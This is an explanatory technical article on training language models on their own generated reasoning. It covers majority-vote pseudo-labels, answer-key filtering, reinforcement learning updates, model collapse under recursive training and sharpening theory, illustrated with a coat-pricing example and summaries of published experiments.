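# Training language models on their own generated reasoning: when self-improvement loops stay stable and when they collapse

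## The training loop and why it might be expected to fail

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually improve one by training it on text that people have written or checked. In self-training, they use the model's own text instead. The model attempts a set of questions, the developers use a rule to select some of the attempts, and they train the model on those. They can then repeat the process with the newly trained model.

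Training a model on its own reasoning is attractive mostly because it costs less. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) point out that expert-written training data is expensive and hard to scale, and that human feedback may teach a model little once the model is about as good as the people supervising it. Questions without worked solutions, however, are plentiful.

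### One problem, eight attempts

A coat costs 40 dollars. A shop raises the price by 10% and then cuts the new price by 10%. What does the coat cost now? The answer is 39.60 dollars, because the cut applies to 44 dollars, not 40.

Suppose a model writes eight attempts at this problem. In five of them, it calculates 44, subtracts 4.40 and gets 39.60. In two, it reasons that a rise and a fall of the same percentage cancel out, and gets 40. In one, it sets up the calculation correctly but makes a subtraction error and gets 39.40. The text before each final answer is called the rationale, or chain of thought.

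The developers then apply a filter, a rule for choosing which attempts to keep. If they have an answer key, they keep the five that end in 39.60. Otherwise, they can treat the most frequent answer as the right one, which here selects the same five. To complete one round, they train the model on those five texts, after which it should reach 39.60 more often than five times in eight.

A weaker model might answer 39.60 three times and 40 five times. Filtering with an answer key would keep the three correct rationales, but a majority vote would keep the five wrong ones, and the model would then train on them.

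### Where the different attempts come from

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{h} \pi_\theta(y_h \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{h-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all the texts that could follow. "Five times in eight" is a rough estimate of the total probability of texts ending in 39.60, however they are worded.

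Sampling from the model means drawing each next token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. Two candidate tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.67 and 0.33 at $T = 2$. A loop that chooses among attempts needs a temperature above zero so that the attempts can differ. As $T$ approaches zero, the model always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), and all eight attempts at the coat problem would be identical.

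The rationale matters because each step the model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. Xuezhi Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, illustrate this with a car park that has 3 cars in it when 2 more arrive. A model could reply "5" at once, but with chain-of-thought prompting it writes that there are 3 cars, that 2 more arrive and that 3 + 2 = 5 before giving the answer.

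### Choosing by majority vote

A vote over rationales has to ignore their wording, so a program extracts the final answer from each response, for instance the number after "The answer is". Write $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ for that answer. With $m$ sampled responses to a question, the majority answer is

$$\hat{a}(x) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{ans}(y_i) = a\}$$

The formula counts how many responses end in each answer $a$ and returns the most common answer. Xuezhi Wang's team named this method self-consistency. If a training loop uses $\hat{a}(x)$ in place of the reference answer (the gold label), then $\hat{a}(x)$ is a pseudo-label.

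Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, offer an intuition for why the most common answer should be right. There are many ways to get a question wrong and very few to get it right, so wrong answers tend to differ while right ones agree. But wrong answers can also agree when a mistake is tempting enough that different lines of reasoning lead to it. In the coat problem, a model can reason that the two percentages cancel, or it can add 4 dollars and then subtract 4, and either way it gets the wrong answer of 40.

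More samples do not help with such a mistake. Haoyu Wang, Ru Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* for a simplified case with two possible answers and an odd number of samples, $m$. Let $\rho$ be the probability that one sample is correct. If $\rho$ is at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$, for some positive margin $\gamma$, the vote is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. For $\rho = 5/8$, that bound is about 36% with 33 samples and about 0.03% with 257. If $\rho$ is at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$, the same expression bounds the probability that the vote is *right*, so adding samples makes the vote more reliably wrong.

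A filter on final answers can also keep faulty reasoning, even when it uses an answer key. Lewkowycz and colleagues count a solution as correct when its final answer matches the reference, whatever the quality of the reasoning before it. Someone who misreads the coat problem and applies the cut first gets 36 dollars, then 39.60. The final answer is correct, so the filter keeps the faulty rationale.

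### Training on what the filter kept

The simplest way to train on the kept rationales is supervised fine-tuning. If $D$ is the set of questions paired with kept responses, training adjusts the parameters to make those responses as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Probabilities sum to one, so whatever the kept responses gain, other responses lose. The filter does the work here. Had the developers trained on all eight attempts in their original proportions, they would have been teaching the model to do what it already does, and a perfect fit would return the same model apart from accidents of sampling. (Over many rounds those accidents can add up to a loss of variety and accuracy, which researchers call model collapse.)

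Reinforcement learning uses the rejected attempts too. Each response earns a reward $r(y)$ of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not, and training tries to raise the average reward. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, write the direction of the update as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[A(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad A(y) = r(y) - \bar{r}(x)$$

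where $J(\theta)$ is the average reward over all questions, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over questions and sampled responses, and $\bar{r}(x)$ is the average reward on question $x$. The gradient term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the parameters that makes response $y$ more likely. The advantage $A(y)$ decides whether to go that way or the opposite way, and how far. For the stronger model the average reward is 0.625, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.375 and each wrong one −0.625. If all eight attempts earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the question would teach nothing. Many implementations also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

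To train without an answer key, Shafayat and colleagues give a reward of 1 to any response that agrees with the majority. This is a self-generated reward, one computed only from the model's own outputs. Wilson, Chengsong Huang and Jiaxin Huang (2026) note in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the majority reward and the gold reward are identical wherever the majority is right, so the two kinds of training differ only on questions where it is wrong. For the weaker model, the vote exactly reverses the right update. The five attempts ending in 40 now get +0.375 each, where an answer key would have given them −0.375, and the three correct ones get −0.625 instead of +0.625.

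### Two ways to score repeated attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt is pass@1. For several attempts there are two scores, and they can disagree badly.

The score pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, it equals $1 - (1-p)^k$, as *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) spells out. In practice $p$ is unknown, so evaluators draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

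$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and then average over questions. Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator in their paper on Codex, an early code-writing model. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), it is valid only if the samples are independent draws from the model for the same prompt. The score maj@k records whether the majority answer of $k$ samples is correct.

On the coat problem, the weaker model has a pass@1 of 37.5% and a pass@4 of 93%, while its maj@8 is zero. It often generates the right answer, but picking that answer out would require an answer key.

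### Why one would expect errors to grow

If training on five wrong rationales raises the weaker model's chance of answering 40 from five in eight to seven in eight, the next round will produce about seven wrong attempts. More wrong text then enters the training data, and the wrong answer has a larger majority. Soon all eight attempts may answer 40. The reinforcement learning update for this question is then zero, and no filter can recover the right answer because none of the attempts contains it.

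Yang and colleagues define self-improvement as a process in which each round depends on earlier results and amplifies them. That definition allows the process to amplify bad results as well as good ones. The majority reward depends only on agreement, so a model that answered "7" to every question would earn the maximum. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out that "better" always means better according to some evaluator. They rank evaluators by strength, from formal verifiers such as proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom, and list self-confirming loops among the typical failures.

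Machine learning researchers met this problem well before language models. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes self-training as one of the earliest approaches to learning from partly labelled data. Developers train a classifier on a small labelled set, such as photographs tagged by hand, and run it on unlabelled examples. They accept predictions above a confidence threshold as pseudo-labels, add those examples to the training set, and train again. If they accepted every prediction at once, the new classifier would perform like the old one. The threshold is hard to set because a low one admits wrong labels, while a very high one relies on confidence scores that the small labelled set may have skewed.

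The typical weakness of the method is confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes how a network trains on its own incorrect predictions, becomes more confident in them, and then tends to resist new changes. One of its remedies is to put a minimum number of truly labelled examples into every training batch. Without that minimum, if only 500 of the 50,000 training images in the standard CIFAR-10 collection are labelled, a batch of 100 contains about one labelled image on average. A language model that trains on its own majority answers has no true labels at all. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Jiaxin Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) places its method in this older tradition and acknowledges that the majority answer is not necessarily correct.

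This does not prove that the loop must fail. The same mechanism reinforces the wrong answer, 40, in the weaker model and the correct answer, 39.60, in the stronger one, and a set of questions will contain cases of both kinds. The outcome depends on the balance between them. It also depends on how training on one question affects the answers to others, which the coat problem alone cannot show.

### The objection from information

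A separate objection is that a model cannot learn from itself what it does not know, even if its errors never grow. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Audrey Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) connects this objection to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. If a model's distribution favours the answer 40, counting its answers or training it on them adds no evidence that 40 is wrong. An answer key adds up to one bit of outside information with each verdict of right or wrong, so the objection applies to loops that have no external check.

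Even there it limits less than it first appears to, because it concerns what a model contains, and a model may contain much that it rarely produces on the first attempt. The weaker model, for example, writes the correct solution three times in eight.

### What the evidence has to settle

These arguments don't settle whether accuracy rises, whether the rise lasts over further rounds, or whether the trained model solves anything that the original could not, so each must be tested by experiment.

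Accuracy here means pass@1 against gold labels, preferably on questions not used in training. Agreement among the model's answers is not a suitable measure, because a loop that rewards agreement can increase it whether the answers are right or wrong.

The loop has to run for long enough to show whether a gain lasts, and a single round is little evidence. *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation* (2020) objects that most older studies looked at one iteration and did not measure how mislabelled examples affected later iterations.

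New ability is the hardest of the three to establish. Suppose training raises a model's pass@1 to the level its maj@k had before, while pass@k stays the same. The model now gives on its first attempt the answers that majority voting could already extract. This is useful because it avoids repeated sampling, but the model solves no more problems within $k$ attempts than it did before. A rise in pass@k at large $k$ would be better evidence, although guessing can inflate that score too. A model with a one-in-fifty chance of guessing an answer has a more than 99% chance of getting it at least once in 256 attempts.

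## Training on unselected output: proofs and experiments

Suppose the developers in the coat example had no filter and trained the model on all eight attempts, right and wrong. This unfiltered loop is the control condition for measuring what a filter contributes to self-training. On average, it doesn't change the model in any particular direction. In practice, random variation in sampling and technical choices do change the model, and in most experiments it gets worse.

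### Why the average update is zero

Fine-tuning on a response $y$ moves the parameters along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. If the responses are samples from the same model, the average of that direction is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

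We first write out the average and apply the rule for differentiating a logarithm. The probabilities then cancel, leaving the derivative of a sum that always equals one.

The coat problem shows the cancellation in numbers. Suppose the model has a single parameter, the log-odds of answering 39.60, and let $p$ be the probability of that answer. Each correct attempt pushes the parameter up by $1-p$, and each wrong one pushes it down by $p$. For the stronger model, with $p = 5/8$, five correct attempts push it up by 5 × 0.375 = 1.875, and three wrong ones push it down by 3 × 0.625 = 1.875. The pushes also cancel for the weaker model, which is right three times in eight, because the more frequent answer gets more pushes but smaller ones.

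This identity holds only at the parameters that produced the samples. For training as a whole, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, use a standard decomposition of the training loss. If $Q$ is the old model's distribution and $R$ the new one's, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\big[-\log R(y)\big] = H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R)$$

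The entropy $H(Q)$ measures how spread out the old model's outputs are, and training the new model cannot change it. The second term measures how far $R$ differs from $Q$ and is zero only when the two are the same, so the best possible new model is a copy of the old one.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested this prediction on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. In each of five rounds, the model gave short answers to 3,000 trivia questions, without writing out any reasoning, and then trained on all of them. The standard version differed from the mathematics in two ways. It trained on each answer twice, and it used top-p truncation, which samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. In this version, the entropy of the model's next-token predictions on its own answers fell by 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117. When the team trained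 on each answer once and turned truncation off, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 in the last. They ran that version only once, but removing either difference alone also slowed the decline, and removing the repeated training slowed it more.

In the standard loop, accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions hardly changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. But among the fifth of answers the model was most confident about, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, so high confidence became a less reliable sign that an answer was correct.

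### How a rare answer disappears

The model can still change when the average change is zero, because developers train it on a finite number of samples, whose frequencies differ from the model's probabilities by chance.

Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability 0.02, the developers draw 50 samples, and the new model reproduces the sample frequencies exactly. The probability that the answer never appears in the sample is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. If it doesn't appear, the new model gives it a probability of zero, and no later round can bring it back. There is a 37% chance that it appears exactly once and keeps its probability of 0.02, and a 26% chance that it appears at least twice and becomes more common. The expected probability is still 0.02, in line with the zero-gradient identity, but even an answer that becomes more common can disappear permanently in a later round.

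*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that if each model copies its sample exactly, the loop eventually reaches a model that gives the same answer every time. The probability that a particular answer is the one that remains equals its probability at the start. On the coat problem, the stronger model would end up always right with probability 5/8 and always wrong with probability 3/8. Over many such questions, expected pass@1 would stay the same, while pass@k would fall to the level of pass@1 because all $k$ attempts would be identical.

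How long this takes depends on the number of samples. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as $V = 1 - \sum_a q_a^2$, where $q_a$ is the probability of answer $a$. This is the chance that two samples give different answers. With $N$ samples per round,

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1} \mid q_t] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) V_t$$

With 50 samples, expected diversity falls by 2% per round and halves in about 34 rounds. With 1,000 samples, it halves in about 690 rounds. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus, so forgetting is slow in these simple settings with many samples.

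A language model does not copy the frequencies in its training sample exactly. It gives every text some probability, so an answer missing from the sample becomes rarer but not impossible. Training on one question also changes the answers to others. Shumailov and colleagues list two sources of error besides sampling: the network may be unable to represent the distribution it is fitting, and the training procedure may be biased. The calculation isolates one cause of drift, but it cannot predict how fast a real model will degrade.

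### The information argument

The data-processing inequality, the theorem behind the information objection, leads to a similar conclusion by another route. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, such as the correct answers to a set of questions. The original training put some information about $W$ into the model $\theta_0$. That model generates data $D$, and training on $D$ produces a new model $\theta_1$:

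$$W \to \theta_0 \to D \to \theta_1$$

If each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it, then

$$I(W; \theta_1) \le I(W; D) \le I(W; \theta_0)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A round can at best preserve the model's information about the right answers.

The argument assumes that no information about $W$ enters by another route. Both an answer key and human-written training data break this assumption. Experimenters can also break it by accident if they use test scores to choose a sampling temperature or a stopping point, because this lets in a little information about the right answers.

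The inequality limits the information a model contains, but not how much of it is readily usable. Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list that contains a single 1 among zeros. In a list of eight entries, the position of the 1 is three bits of information, and checking four entries yields two of those bits on average. Checking more entries makes more of the information usable, although the list hasn't changed. On similar grounds, Audrey Huang and colleagues answer the information objection with sharpening, which shifts probability toward outputs the model already rates highly.

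### What happened to real models

Shumailov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text; a perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 34 tokens. They then had the model read each 64-token block of the articles and write the next 64 tokens, trained the next model on that synthetic text, and repeated the process.

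Without any original data in later rounds, the models still learned part of the task but lost some performance, which the paper gives as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". By the ninth round, a model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team penalized repetition, perplexity doubled.

In that experiment, the team generated text by beam search rather than random sampling. Beam search, as used there, keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step to look for a highly probable text overall. This favours text to which the model already assigns high probability, so the average update was not zero, and chance variation in sampling alone cannot explain the result.

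Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, used a harsher loop. They had GPT-2 generate one short text, updated the model on it, and repeated. In their published example, GPT-2 collapsed into repetition after 133 updates. Its loss on its own text approached zero while its loss on Wikipedia text rose. Collapse came sooner at higher learning rates and in larger versions of GPT-2.

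Two features of this design encourage collapse. Each update used a single text, which maximised sampling noise. The model also sampled at temperature 0.8, so its training texts favoured likely tokens more than its own probabilities did. If the model fitted these texts perfectly in every round, ten rounds would reduce the effective temperature from 1 to $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$, close to greedy decoding.

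Larger models and larger samples gave a milder result. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of the open model OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens of text and continued its pre-training on them. It wrote each text either without a prompt or from a prompt of 3 or 64 tokens of the original training data. After three rounds, the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning had fallen from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the 7B model, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the 13B model, depending on the prompt length. Perplexity on the original training data had also risen in every case.

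Nakamura and colleagues also tried filtering the text by the model's own perplexity. They had the 7B model write three times as much text and kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. After one round, the scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.5 without the filter and 59.9 before training. The filter may have prevented a small loss, but it did not raise the score above its starting point.

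To check whether the training settings were to blame, the team ran a round on a billion tokens of real text from OLMo-2's second training stage. The 7B model rose to 60.6, while the 13B model stayed at 65.3. For the 13B model, then, real text did less harm than self-generated text but brought no improvement. Real text also did better in comparisons judged by GPT-4o, another language model. Samples of the original training data beat the 7B model's unprompted writing 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third.

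Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent to naive self-training, and that successful loops probably improve because of "external intelligence" in pipelines that people designed. Their experiments support the first claim better than the second, because none of them tested a successful pipeline.

*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced some reports of rapid collapse to reuse of the random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, giving one seed to a whole batch of requests makes every response use the same draws. If the next round reuses the seed, those draws favor the same tokens again, after training has already made them more likely. With a shared and repeated seed, the share of distinct four-word sequences in text from StableLM-2-1.6B fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds, whereas it ended at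 0.95 when each round used a new shared seed.

Even with separate seeds, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three rounds, although their wording stayed varied. The seed problem also does not explain the OPT-125m result, because that experiment used beam search, which makes no random draws.

### When sampling settings supply a direction

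In two recent experiments, models improved by training on their own unchecked responses. Both experiments changed how the model sampled, so the zero-gradient identity did not apply.

*A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces SePT, which samples at a low temperature and trains at a temperature of one. This makes the model's most likely outputs even more likely. If the choice between 39.60 and 40 came down to a single token, sampling the weaker model at a temperature of 0.5 would reduce the share of correct answers from 37.5% to about 26%. Training on those samples would make the weaker model worse, although the same method would improve the stronger one.

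On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SePT raised pass@1 over six mathematics benchmarks from 22.7% to 39.5%, and pass@32 from 61.0% to 67.9%. The lower figures are for the original model at its best single temperature. Temperature mattered a great deal, since pass@1 was only 19.3% when Li and colleagues sampled and trained at a temperature of one throughout. But the result of this control did not exactly match what the identity predicts. Its average over pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 was 44.6, whereas the original model scored 38.2 at a temperature of one. One possible reason is that the software averaged the loss over tokens, while the identity requires a sum over each whole response. Only two of nine starting models improved on this average by clearly more than the statistical uncertainty.

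Sampling at a higher temperature can help too. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems and trained them on the solutions without running any of them. They removed only empty responses and one-line stubs. On the benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Its pass@5 on hard problems rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, so the model had not settled on one kind of solution. Changing the original model's temperature alone never raised its pass@1 above 43.5%.

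Their explanation is that at some positions in code only one token is right, though many wrong ones keep a little probability, while at other positions several approaches would work. Truncation removes the unlikely wrong tokens from the training data, and a high temperature keeps the workable approaches in it. Truncation is a kind of filter that selects tokens by their probability rather than whole responses by their answers. These gains therefore do not contradict the proofs, but they show that a loop can select its training data without checking or comparing answers.

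### Keeping the original data

In the simplest collapse experiments, each round's synthetic data replaces all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), instead proposed keeping the real data, adding each round's output to it, and training on the whole pool. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) summarizes this and related work as finding that the error then stays bounded.

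The rare-answer example shows why. If the pool starts with 50 real samples and gains 50 generated ones each round, an answer that appears once in the real data never leaves it. Each new batch is also a smaller share of the pool, so its random sampling errors have less effect. Assuming exact copying again, expected diversity falls by 0.5% in the first round, 0.22% in the second, and only about 1.3% in total over infinitely many rounds. When each new batch replaces the old data instead, expected diversity falls by 2% every round.

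The share of real data in this pool shrinks toward zero, which turns out not to matter. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reaches that conclusion for models that fit a bell curve to data, even when training treats real and generated samples alike. Zenil and colleagues likewise correct the stronger claim that real data must keep some minimum share. In their model, each round mixes the true distribution $P$ into the current one with weight $\alpha_t$:

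$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\, Q_t$$

The gap between the model and the truth vanishes if the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but half of it remains forever if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The weights can approach zero and the gap will still vanish, as long as their sum grows without limit. When sampling noise is included, the number of samples must also grow fast enough to keep that noise small. Accumulating old data limits the damage, whereas a continuing supply of real data can also correct the first model's errors.

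Accumulation requires a training set that keeps growing. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) instead studies a fixed budget, with set quotas of fresh real data and of the previous model's output. It estimates the probability of failure within a given number of rounds.

Experiments on language models suggest that real data helps, with some complications. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance declined only slightly. However, they trained for ten passes over the data in this run and five in the run without original articles, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the real text. Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's trivia answers with reference answers. Accuracy on the separate multiple-choice test was 56.9%, almost the same as without the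 reference answers, and the model became underconfident, with average confidence 19 percentage points below its accuracy.

Researchers disagree about how much model collapse matters in practice. One reply to the original warnings is *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), a position paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), such replies argue that severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and that collapse may be milder in realistic training.

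### Where the proofs stop applying

None of these results covers a loop in which a filter selects responses by their answers. For the stronger model in the coat example, the three wrong attempts exactly cancelled the push of 1.875 from the five correct ones. If a filter discards the wrong attempts, that push remains and the average update is no longer zero. A majority vote on the weaker model's attempts selects the wrong answer, 40, and leaves an equally large push toward it.

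## What selecting among samples changes: the theory

When a filter discards some of the attempts, the average training update from the rest follows the gradient of the probability that an attempt passes the filter. Filtered training therefore moves the model toward whatever the filter accepts, and whether accuracy rises depends on what that is.

### The filter as a reward

Let $F(y)$ be 1 if the filter keeps response $y$ and 0 if it does not. The pass rate and its gradient are

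$$P(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, F(y), \qquad \nabla_\theta P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[F(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The expression on the right is the average fine-tuning update when rejected responses count as zero. One small step of fine-tuning on filtered samples therefore raises the pass rate on average. In the coat example, the five correct attempts give a total push of 1.875, or 0.234 per attempt across all eight. This matches $p(1-p)$ for $p = 5/8$, the rate at which $p$ rises with the log-odds.

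Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe *STaR*, an early loop that filters rationales with an answer key, as an approximation to a policy gradient, the standard reinforcement learning update. They call it an approximation because it uses the model's greedy response instead of a random sample and takes many gradient steps on the same batch of data.

Reinforcement learning also uses the rejected attempts, but this does not change the average direction of the update, because the average reward it subtracts contributes nothing by the zero-gradient identity. In the coat example, multiplying each push by its advantage gives a total of 5 × 0.375² + 3 × 0.625² = 1.875, the same as with the filter. Subtracting the average reward makes the update vary less from one batch to the next. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes supervised fine-tuning, filtered fine-tuning and several reinforcement learning methods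 in a common form, where they differ in the source of the responses and the coefficient that multiplies each response's gradient.

When the filter is a majority vote, $P$ is the probability of agreeing with the vote. The vote changes as the model changes, so the objective also changes between rounds. Each round trains the model toward the latest vote as if it were correct.

### Why fresh samples matter

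Like the zero-gradient identity, the equivalence between filtering and a policy gradient holds only at the parameters that produced the samples. If training continues on the same kept responses, it approaches a fixed target. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes that target as the distribution that generated the data, reweighted by reward. For a filter that keeps or discards, it is the old model's distribution restricted to responses that pass:

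$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, F(y)}{P(\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

Training is stable because the objective has an upper limit. An objective that penalizes rejected responses has no such limit, since training can keep making them less likely indefinitely, and doing this on old samples can ruin the model.

However, the target still reflects the old model's habits. Suppose a model uses a careful method half the time and a careless one the other half, and reaches the right answer with probability 0.8 using the careful method and 0.2 using the careless one. The careful method then accounts for 80% of the kept rationales. Further training on those texts cannot raise that share, but sampling from the trained model and filtering again raises it to 94%. *RL-STaR* (2024) analyses how a filter on final answers can gradually suppress bad intermediate steps without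 examining them, provided that the starting model favours good ones.

Experiments give some support to the idea that resampling matters. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared filtered fine-tuning with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same question. Both methods used answer keys and drew new samples throughout training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 52.3% with plain filtering and to 56.3% with GRPO. Filtering with a correction for slightly outdated samples reached 56.1%.

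Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, instead sampled only once, from the starting model. On a counting task with 73 training questions, filtered fine-tuning left Qwen3-4B-Base at 66.9%, about where it began (67.3%), while GRPO reached 77.8%. Three rounds of filtering with resampling reached 70.1%, about 30% of the way from the single-round result to GRPO's. The rest of the difference could come from GRPO resampling far more often (300 times instead of three) or from its use of failed attempts, and the experiment does not separate the two.

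Chaudhry also ran GRPO with a coin flip as the reward. Because this reward doesn't depend on the response, the average update is zero, as it is for unfiltered data. Accuracy fell to 47.7% in the single run. Sampling noise remains even when the average update is zero, and it may also explain a result from Xiong and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning without a baseline and gave wrong answers a reward of −1. Questions with only wrong attempts harmed training, and discarding them accounted for most of GRPO's improvement over this method.

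### Sharpening: the model's own rating as the filter

In these experiments an answer key supplied $F$. The theory of sharpening covers loops that have no key. Audrey Huang and colleagues replace the external verdict with a self-reward, $r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$, which is any score computed from the starting model alone. Sharpening means training a model to produce the responses that have the highest self-reward. The self-reward could be the model's verdict when prompted to judge a response, or the total probability of all responses with the same final answer, which a majority vote estimates. Most of their theorems use the simplest choice, the log-probability of the whole response:

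$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable response. Suppose a model begins a response with token A with probability 0.6 and with token B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, while after B there is only one. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends with a response of probability 0.3, although the response starting with B has probability 0.4. Audrey Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding is certain to find the most probable response once its probability is above one half. A loop therefore only has to sharpen the model past that point for greedy decoding to find that response.

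They analyse two ways of training. In the supervised version, the developers draw $N$ responses to each question, keep the one with the highest self-reward and fine-tune on it. In the reinforcement learning version, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where the second term penalises distance from the starting model and $\beta$ sets how heavily. With log-probability as the self-reward, the exact solution is

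$$\pi^\star_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, this squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the coat problem had only one response for each answer, the stronger model would go from 62.5% correct to 74%. The weaker model would get worse, as it would if trained on samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely response.

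### How many samples sharpening needs

A loop can only keep a response that it has sampled. If $y^\star(x)$ is the model's most probable response to question $x$, the coverage coefficient measures how hard it is to find:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

This coefficient is the average number of samples needed for the response to first appear. If the response has probability 0.01 on every question, the coefficient is 100, and it takes 459 samples to have a 99% chance of seeing the response at least once. Hard questions dominate the average. If the probability is 0.5 on half the questions and 0.001 on the other half, the coefficient is 501.

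Audrey Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that works by sampling from the model and looking up the probabilities it assigns needs a number of samples that grows with $C_{\text{cov}}$. The supervised version needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon^2$ samples, times a factor for the complexity of the model class, to sharpen all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions. This nearly matches the lower bound. Choosing the number of samples separately for each question can reduce $1/\epsilon^2$ to $1/\epsilon$.

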